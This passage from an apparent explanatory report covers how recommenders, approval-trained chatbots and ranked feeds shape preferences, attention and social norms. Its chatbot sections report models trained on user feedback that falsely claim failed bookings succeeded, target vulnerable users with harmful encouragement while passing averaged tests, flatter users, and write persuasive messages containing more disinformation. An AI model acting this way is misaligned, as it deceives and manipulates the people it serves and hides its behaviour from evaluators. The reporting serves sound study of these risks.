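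The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences. The first was the preferences users had at the time, which gave an ordinary engagement score. The second was the preferences users had at the start. The third was the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for how people change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences after random recommendations |
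|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its items were worth nothing by the users' original standards. The myopic recommender also moved users towards the profitable regions, though less strongly. The researchers made the third recommender by adding the other two scores to the training objective. This reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised version, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

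A penalty of this kind works only if the company gives it enough weight. In the ten-step example, item X is worth 0.5 per step by the user's starting taste, or 5.0 in total, while Y is still worth 6.0. If the company adds these values to the clicks with equal weight, X scores 8.6 + 5.0 = 13.6 and Y scores 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0, so X still wins. For Y to win, the company would have to weight the starting taste more than 2.6 times as heavily as the clicks and accept fewer clicks.

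The penalty would also discourage the chess channel. The researchers accept this drawback because they see no way to list every change a person would welcome, and they would rather flag too many changes than too few. Companies also can't observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices, and its scores ranked the long-horizon recommenders in the same order as the true preferences did. But the people in this test were simulated too, and the researchers expect real people to change in more complicated ways.

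### What has been shown on live platforms

The recommender results above come from simulations that researchers designed so that the system could change users and would usually earn more reward by doing so. They show that training can find such an opportunity where it exists, but they can't show how often it exists with real users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

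By then, large platforms were already using reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite its use at Facebook, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real recommenders. But a long-horizon system could gain engagement by serving people well, by changing them, or both, and better performance does not show which happened. To find out, a platform could randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon feed for several months, then offer everyone the same items and see whether the two groups' choices had diverged.

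The evidence from X and Twitter in the previous section doesn't show whether a feed changes its users' tastes. Milli and colleagues measured only reactions to single tweets. Bier's statement about angry replies describes a feed that changed in response to its users, and it would be true even if their tastes had stayed the same.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A company can also train an LLM on its users' reactions, for example by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up. The LLM can exploit what people already like to hear, so it may not need to change anyone. One result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

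Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from simulated users, who were themselves LLMs. After only a few rounds of training, the model behaved badly in each of four settings:

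- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking failed for technical reasons, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

The smoking case is the closest to item X. Simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model gained by influencing what they did. Williams and colleagues concede this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and politics settings, by contrast, the model produced a single reply and the user rated it, so the model had no later chance to benefit from having changed the user.

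The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful replies. When these vulnerable users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions had hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

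This kind of targeting is hard to detect with tests that average over many users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. The researchers think that training on paid annotators' ratings carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

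Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, though the model looked better on standard tests. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming success and started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

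The experiments are now two years old and involved small models, although the same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also don't directly support the idea that longer planning makes matters worse. Training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. No real users took part, but Williams and colleagues point to a contemporary study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

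### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

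The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and went ahead because of the favourable user data. The training and the A/B test both depended on user approval, so if users rewarded flattery, the test would not expose it as a fault.

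This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the users were real. But the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. It also doesn't show that the model changed its users, most of whom had the new version for only a few days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy today and regret next month, but it protects only users who eventually become dissatisfied. The ten-step example suggests that a system rewarded for satisfaction over many months can also gain by making people more dependent on it or less willing to hear disagreement.

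### Moloch's Bargain

ChatGPT users rated replies that were meant to help them. Advertisers and campaigners, by contrast, want to win over an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines the effects of training an LLM for that purpose. The title refers to competitive success that a model achieves by becoming less honest or less safe.

The researchers used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

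For each source, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who read both messages, commented on them and chose one. Each person had a short fictional biography, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other message. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which may explain why one message won. A single training run took one or two hours on one graphics processor, so even a small firm could afford it.

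The researchers then ran contests between the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new sources per task. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself, so they reported the gain as percentage points above 50. In sales, Llama gained about 6 points under both methods, while Qwen gained almost nothing (0.1 and 0.5). Gains ranged from 2.4 to 4.9 points in elections and from 2.4 to 7.5 on social media.

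To look for harmful content, the researchers had GPT-4o check every message. It flagged these shares:

| Harm and task | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
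| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows. The exception was in social media disinformation, the measure that also had the most dramatic result. Text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but reduced Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. Llama still won more contests than before, so at least in that case the model became more popular without inventing more figures. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation increased even though the model barely gained any customers.

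### The paired figures in the abstract

For sales and elections, the gain and the increase in harm belong to different trained models, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise by pairing each gain with an increase in harm.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm for the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% more |
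| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.2% and 8.5% more |
| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement (same model and method) | 188.6% and 16.3% more |

Correcting the pairs makes the sales result look milder and the election result mixed, because the matching figure for disinformation is higher. The gains are also easy to misread. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

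Some of the increases in harm are tiny in absolute terms. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, and the original and trained models scored exactly the same in two of them, so the whole increase comes from one run. Qwen's social media result is much more robust, with flagged posts rising from 17 to roughly 49 and little variation between runs.

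The labels can also be narrower or broader than their names imply. The disinformation check flags only quantitative claims that do not appear in the source. It caught a post that claimed 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78, but it would miss an invented quotation. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate could use without saying anything false. People who reviewed 20 examples for each check mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but found that it had missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

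El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The trained models again won more contests. On average, populism increased by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation increased by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

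The experiment doesn't show why harm increased in the cases where it did. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase could come from any further training on the model's own messages, regardless of which messages the audience preferred. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of further training from the effect of audience preference. The simulated audience also saw only the competing messages, so it had no article or product to check them against. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

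### What the human test adds

El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They paired descriptions of 49 products by the Llama model trained with text feedback for sales with those by the untrained model. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they had 38 participants. Each saw about half the pairs and said which description would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulated audience.

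The researchers calculate that a result this far from 50% would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. They treat all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and 19 people judged each pair. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than they calculate, but the result is reasonable evidence that training on a simulated audience can make sales copy more appealing to real people.

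The test is not evidence that people reward deception. Participants did not buy anything, and the test did not measure whether they believed a false claim or would have minded one. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches for misrepresentation, so if the 49 products were typical, one or two would have been flagged. In that case, most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The test also did not cover election speeches or social media posts, where the simulated results for disinformation were largest.

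## Attention: competition for a limited supply

The Llama model that El and Zou trained on sales pitches won about 56% of its contests against a rival without that training. If every seller ran the same training, the average seller would be back at 50%, because the audience chooses only one of the two pitches in each contest. People's attention is also limited, so much of what a sender gains from more numerous or catchier messages comes from other senders.

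### A model of the contest

Suppose *n* senders compete for an audience whose attention is worth *V* in total, for example in advertising income. Each sender decides how much material to produce, at a cost of *c* per unit, and receives a share of the attention equal to its share of the material. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study spending on political favours.

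If a sender makes *x* units and the others make *Y* units between them, the sender's profit is

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *cx*

The sender adds units until one more would bring in only as much as it costs. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives

*VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = *c*

If all the senders are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Substituting these gives the equilibrium effort, the amount at which no sender can do better by changing its own output:

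*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*)

With ten senders, *V* = 100 and *c* = 1, each makes 9 units. Together they spend 90 of the 100 at stake. Each receives 10, spends 9 and keeps 1.

All ten would be better off making 1 unit each, because each would get the same share of attention and keep 9. But if they agreed to do this, a sender who broke the agreement and made 21 units would get 70% of the attention and keep 49, so the agreement would probably collapse.

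Suppose AI writes the material and *c* falls to 0.1. Each sender makes 90 units but still spends 9, gets a tenth of the attention and keeps 1, so the senders are no better off. Their readers, however, face 900 units instead of 90. A reader with time for 45 units could once look at half of the material, and can now look at only a twentieth. To keep looking at half, she would have to give each unit a tenth of the time.

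Senders adopt the cheaper tool anyway because the first one to use it does very well. While the other nine still make 9 units each, the first sender can make 90 units for the same spending of 9, win about 53% of the attention and have a net gain of about 44. Each of the others now loses nearly 4, so they have to adopt the tool too or leave. Once they have all adopted it, the first sender no longer has an advantage, but the volume of material stays higher.

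### Quality, filters and entry

The model does not account for quality. Readers benefit from the rivalry if ten newspapers spend 90 on better reporting, but get very little if the papers spend it on ten versions of the same story. The model also holds *V* fixed. AI could raise it by producing things people want to read, or lower it by making the channel so tiresome that people leave. Even if *V* fell by half, each sender in the example would produce 45 units, five times as many as before AI.

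Filters can remove much of the extra volume. One that blocked nine items in ten at random would cut what readers see back to 90 units. It would not change the senders' shares, so they would go on producing 900 units, and someone would have to pay for the filtering. A filter that could recognise good material would do better, because it would give senders a reason to improve what they send.

Ranking can also make posting in volume less profitable. X, for instance, lowers the score of a second post by the same author. If a sender's share grew only with the square root of its output, each extra post would add less than the one before. Each sender would then produce half as much, but output would still rise tenfold when costs fell, from 4.5 units before AI to 45 after.

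Cheaper production also attracts new senders. In the model each sender keeps *V*/*n*², so ten senders can break even if entering the contest costs 1, and a hundred can if it costs 0.01. With *c* at 0.1, going from ten senders to a hundred raises the total only from 900 units to 990, which suggests that entry matters much less than the cost of each unit.

New entrants may still do harm that a count of units does not capture. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of online news, describes a model by Akerlof and colleagues in which firms invest in grabbing attention. In the model, new entrants scatter the attention people need for material that rewards sustained reading or viewing. Shallow material can then crowd out deeper material, and people can end up worse off as entry gets cheaper.

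Suppose a long article takes twenty minutes to read, and each competing app has a 5% chance of pulling the reader away before the end. With ten apps, the reader finishes the article about 60% of the time, and with fifty apps, about 8%. The article is just as good, but a publisher who knows these odds has less reason to commission another like it.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

In a ranked feed, senders compete to provoke reactions as well as to fill space. Platforms also compete with one another, and hostile posts may help them keep users. The working paper *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding such posts and measuring what users did.

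In July 2022, researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts aimed at American desktop users. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their activity. After two weeks, the extension started hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them without notifying them, and continued for six weeks. It hid nothing from the other 351.

The extension used software that scores a text from 0 to 1. The score predicts what fraction of people would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. "Women are not as smart as men" scores 0.63. According to the working paper, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an article by one of the researchers, gives the threshold as 0.2.

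The extension hid 7% of all posts, comments and replies, which made the text users saw 73% less toxic on average. The platforms' software did not appear to adjust, since it kept sending both groups equally toxic posts.

| Outcome | Change per user | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less | −9.2% |
| Adverts seen on Facebook | 2.3 a day fewer | −27% |
| Adverts seen on Twitter | 0.5 a day fewer | −6% |
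| Time on 38 other websites | 1.8 minutes a day more | +22% |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments on Facebook | | −30% |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments on Twitter | | −25% |

An index that combined nine measures of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 SD. The effect was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube, where people mainly come for the videos and the extension hid only text. Facebook and Twitter lost an estimated $440 in advertising revenue between them, roughly a dollar or less per participant. But for a company with billions of users, a 9% fall in time spent would be a serious loss.

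Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and its new abstract reports effects in the same directions.

### Where the attention went

Most of the extra time on other websites went to other social media, such as Reddit. Those websites gained 1.8 minutes a day, more than the 1.3 minutes Facebook lost, so hiding toxic posts seems to have moved people's attention more than it freed it.

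The contest model would predict this if hostile posts were a kind of effort. A platform that cuts back alone loses users to its rivals, but if all the platforms cut back together, their shares might hardly change. The experiment could not test what happens when they all cut back, because the extension did not change the other websites. Similarly, Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) conclude in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that what governments can achieve through regulation is limited because it pushes users towards less regulated spaces.

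The fall in users' own toxicity matters most for the shared supply. The extension hid nothing that participants wrote themselves, yet their posts and comments were less toxic. They may have taken the tone around them as a guide to what was normal, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. Either way, people outside the experiment received less toxic posts from them. Facebook's figures for the participants would include the lost minutes and adverts but not this benefit to others.

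### How far to trust the experiment

The sample was unusual because participants were heavy desktop users who had responded to an advert on Twitter. The extension also could not hide anything on their phones. Participants might have made up for lost time on the mobile apps, which would make the fall in engagement look larger than it was. The researchers could check this only for Twitter, where participants also posted less from their phones.

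Removing 7% of a feed tuned for engagement might lower engagement even if the missing posts were harmless. The researchers reply that another experiment on Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources without reducing the time people spent there. They also found that hiding toxic posts barely changed the mix of topics. A third group that lost an equal number of non-toxic posts would have tested this possibility more directly.

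They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, without a personalised feed. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing by doing so. This supports the idea that toxicity itself arouses curiosity.

Whether it makes readers worse off is less clear. The researchers asked people how much money they would want for a future task reading similar posts. There was some evidence that people demanded more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version.

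In a later experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from a random selection of 664 desktop users, again for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people above a cut-off for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people may have felt lonelier, or less morally superior once they saw less bad behaviour.

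This surprising result comes from a single working paper and needs replication. If it holds, hiding hostile posts may benefit a user's readers while making the user feel worse.

### How ranking changes what people produce

A platform's ranking selects among existing posts, but it also gives people a reason to write certain kinds of posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, Clementson (2026) argues that research on feeds has concentrated on whether they change users' beliefs and has neglected their effect on what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

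To see how strong such selection could be, suppose 10% of posts are angry, an angry post reaches 20% more people than a calm one, and in each round the number of posts in each style grows in proportion to its reach. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by 20% every round. It starts at 1 to 9, reaches roughly 1 to 1 after 12 rounds and roughly 9 to 1 after 24.

This can happen without any individual becoming angrier, because calm writers who get little response may give up and newcomers may copy whatever is popular. It also doesn't require any reader to change her mind, which is how Clementson reconciles mixed findings about short-term persuasion with a serious risk to the information supply. Trials that change the feeds of a few individuals miss such a shift because everyone in them draws on the same pool of posts.

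The calculation assumes that angry posts keep their advantage however common they become. But people may tire of them, and calm posts may stand out more when they are rare. The share of angry posts could therefore settle well below 90%. Finding out where it would settle requires evidence about real creators.

### Do creators adapt?

News outlets have the means and the motive to adapt. As Capozza and colleagues explain, a print editor knew how many copies a newspaper sold but not which articles sold them. An online editor can see the clicks on each article almost at once, test different headlines and change the framing. Each online article also earns its own advertising income, which weakens the old practice of using entertaining stories to help pay for investigations.

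American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022. Among publicly traded newspaper companies, the digital share of that revenue rose from 17% in 2011 to 48% in 2022. Subscriptions only partly free newspapers from competing for attention, because many new subscribers come through social media and news aggregators. So even a newspaper that would prefer to ignore engagement has to publish some stories that rank well on those platforms.

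Capozza and colleagues report that major German newspapers are considerably more likely to use emotional headlines online than in print, which fits this account. The comparison is useful because it looks at the same newspapers in both formats. Ranking is one possible cause of the difference. Others are that online headlines often have to attract readers without the article beside them, and that online readers may be different people from print readers.

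In a 2026 survey across 48 markets, 77% of respondents had watched online news video in the previous week, though a majority said they preferred reading the news to watching it. Capozza and colleagues infer that supply and platform ranking, more than demand, explain much of the growth in video. But video has also become far cheaper to make, as smartphones have replaced camera crews, so publishers might have produced more of it however platforms ranked it.

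The evidence suggests that online engagement has a limited effect on how negative politicians' posts are. Many studies have found that politicians' negative and uncivil posts get more engagement, and researchers suspect that this encourages more such posts. *Trapped in a Vicious Cycle of Political Negativity and Incivility* (2025) reports this cycle only before elections. This may be because politicians care most about online reactions when votes are at stake. The finding also suggests that the cycle can stop once the incentive weakens.

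The fall in toxicity among Beknazar-Yuzbashev's participants is the best evidence here that a feed can change what people write, because the researchers assigned the treatment at random. But it doesn't directly test Clementson's argument, which is about people who change because the ranking rewards them, not because they see different posts. A direct test would reduce the reach of angry posts by some randomly chosen creators, leave other creators alone, and compare what the two groups wrote several months later. A platform could run this test fairly easily, but an outside researcher couldn't do it with a browser extension.

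Creators probably respond to ranking, since their income or influence depends on it. It is much less certain how far this has changed the overall supply of content.

### AI-written material

Creators who adapt still have to write each article or film each video. Generative AI reduces this work and also makes it easier to rewrite the same story for different readers. Capozza and colleagues distinguish this rewriting from choosing which stories a reader sees or changing a headline, because the text itself now varies between readers. They cite recent evidence that news production relies increasingly on generative AI.

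Repetition was common long before these tools. A study cited in the review found that less than a third of what French online news media published in 2013 was original reporting. AI may therefore intensify an existing habit of repackaging other people's work. If so, a large increase in articles could add very little new information.

The contest model predicts how much people will produce, which can differ greatly from how much AI-written material users see. Suppose AI writes 90% of new posts, but the ranking is 27 times as likely to show a given human post as a given AI post, perhaps because the human post comes from an account the user knows. Only 25% of the posts in people's feeds would then be AI-written. A ranking that favoured AI posts could instead push their share above 90%. Counts of AI-written web pages or uploads therefore don't measure AI's share of a feed. Estimating that share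 requires records of what users were shown, and platforms hold most of those records.

Capozza and colleagues cite a study that recorded what Americans saw on their smartphones during the 2024 election. The median participant was exposed to election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day, and saw sports and entertainment celebrities almost ten times as much as politicians. Social media accounted for more than 30 times as much exposure to news content as news apps did.

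Someone who spends 21 seconds a day on an election cannot read ten times as many articles about it just because they have become cheaper to write. Cheaply produced material can affect what she learns only by displacing something else, and on social media the ranking largely determines what it displaces. AI-written posts that she never sees still do some harm, because the platform has to sort through them and new human writers have to stand out among them.

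## Norms: how feeds distort what people think others do

A post that takes up someone's attention can also change her idea of what is normal. People learn norms mainly by watching what others do and what they approve of. Someone starting a new job notices whether her colleagues eat at their desks, and whether anyone minds when she takes a long lunch. According to *How we learn social norms*, newcomers form a first guess from observations like these, then act on it and adjust it based on the reactions they get.

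Posts in a feed show what people do, and like counts seem to show what others approve of. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 16-year-old whose feed is full of posts urging people to marry at 18 and have children by 20. The girl knows that not everyone lives like this, but says the posts make "it seem like it's supposed to be". Another teenager was tired of the prom posts that kept appearing in her feed, but didn't think they had changed how she felt about prom.

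### Why a feed is a biased sample

A user's feed depends on whom she follows, who posts and what the ranking promotes, and each of these can make it less representative of what people do.

Popular accounts appear in many people's feeds and unpopular ones in few. This is an example of the friendship paradox, which is that in any network where some people have more connections than others, people's friends have more connections than average. *The friendship paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that 98% of Twitter users had fewer followers than the people they followed. So if popular people drink more than others, for example, drinking will look more common than it is.

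The people who post also differ from those who stay silent. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) invited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 commented. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent, but those who did comment wrote more than other commenters. Paying people $2 for each day they commented somewhat narrowed the gap between active and quiet members.

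Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 30 are hostile. Each hostile user posts ten times as often as an ordinary one, and the ranking shows each hostile post three times as often as an ordinary post because it attracts replies. For every 970 views of posts by the 970 ordinary users, there are then 30 × 10 × 3 = 900 views of posts by hostile users. Hostile users are 3% of the population, but they supply 48% of what people see (900 of 1,870 views).

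Without the ranking boost, hostile posts would still make up 300 of the 1,270 posts, or 24%. A chronological feed would therefore also exaggerate hostility, but by half as much. The arithmetic would be the same if the 30 accounts were AI personas built to fake a consensus.

Like counts are also misleading because they make more visible posts look more popular. Even if viewers are equally likely to like any post they see, a hostile post collects three times as many likes as an ordinary one because it gets three times as many views.

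Counting authors instead of posts wouldn't help a reader much at first. In a random sample of 50 posts from this feed, she would see about 24 hostile posts by roughly 17 people and 26 ordinary posts by about 26 people, and would conclude that 40% of users are hostile. Her estimate would approach 3% only after many visits, as she noticed the same 30 names coming back.

Real feeds are usually much less hostile than this. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' extension, for example, hid only 7% of posts, comments and replies.

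### How many people post harmful content

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked people to guess the results of earlier research on Reddit and Facebook users. The Reddit figure covers active accounts over 18 months. A comment counted as severely toxic if software predicted that nine in ten people would see it that way.

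| Behaviour | Average guess | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a severely toxic comment on Reddit at least once | 41% | 3.1% |
| Shared false news on Facebook at least once | 47% | 8.5% |
| Shared ten or more false news articles on Facebook | 37% | under 0.5% |

The 3.1% of Reddit accounts that had posted something severely toxic produced a third of all content on the site, about 16 times as much per account as the rest. But that third includes all their harmless comments, so it doesn't measure how toxic Reddit is.

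Political posting is also concentrated. About 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online, according to *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026). *The Funhouse Mirror* (Sustainable Media Center, 2026) reports a US figure of 97% from an interview with the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who added that these users tend to hold extreme views.

The size of the error on Reddit depends heavily on the definition of toxicity. If a comment counts as toxic when only half of people would call it severely toxic, 33% of accounts have posted one, and the average guess is 8 points too high. Lee and colleagues argue that participants understood the strict definition, because in a second study they were good at picking out the comments the software had flagged.

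### How likes teach outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares lead people to express more moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

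When users' outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. This estimate accounts for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week. The effect is small, since someone who would have written 40 outraged tweets would write 41. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded.

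Users in ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own ideology. But outraged people may choose to join such networks, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an unfamiliar network. One group saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other saw none. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes they got.

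In the first experiment, participants made their first choice before they had received any likes. Those who had seen the outraged feed chose the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed chose the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Outraged tweets then earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often as the task went on.

The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes and told them to learn what the network preferred. The experiments therefore show that people can pick up a norm from a dozen tweets, but they don't show how much people would care about following it on a real platform.

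Other research supports the idea that people learn from likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, also from 2021, found signs of reward learning in four large datasets on people's posting. In the Reddit communities that Oswald and colleagues set up, people whose earlier comments had received upvotes later commented more. But these results concern how much people post, not how outraged they sound.

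### Reading too much outrage into posts

To infer a norm from a feed, people also have to judge how strongly others feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had been.

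In each of three studies, readers overestimated tweet writers' outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They did not overestimate happiness. People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The researchers couldn't fully tell whether readers had misread the tweets or writers had exaggerated their feelings in them. Writers may also have played down their outrage when a university asked about it.

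The researchers then built two feeds from tweets whose authors had reported similar levels of outrage. One feed contained tweets whose outrage readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets they had judged more accurately. In an experiment with 600 people, those who saw the overestimated tweets rated the network's collective outrage at 5.8 on average, while those who saw the other feed rated it at 3.5. The overestimated tweets had averaged only 5.3 when people judged them one at a time, so people seem to give the angriest posts extra weight when they judge a group.

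Goldenberg and Willer (2023), in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, point out that the distortion can build up. People may express more emotion than they feel, and readers may then overestimate what each person expressed and overestimate the group's emotion by even more.

In another experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the overestimated tweets thought it more appropriate to post outraged tweets to the network. They also thought its members felt much colder towards political opponents, guessing an average of 16 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 48 in the other group.

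These participants knew nothing about the network except a page of angry-sounding tweets, so it was sensible to conclude that its members were angry and accepted angry posts. The experiment shows that the choice of posts can change the norm people infer, even when the people posting are no angrier.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, re-analysed the data and found an error that had duplicated observations in the first three studies. All the reported effects held after he corrected it. This makes it less likely that the effects came from a mistake in the analysis, but a test on new participants and another platform would be more informative.

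### Why algorithms amplify what people copy

Brady and other colleagues proposed a broader explanation in 2023. People pay special attention to prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional ("PRIME") information. These biases are often useful. Copying successful people saves a lot of trial and error, and noticing who breaks the rules helps a group keep cooperating.

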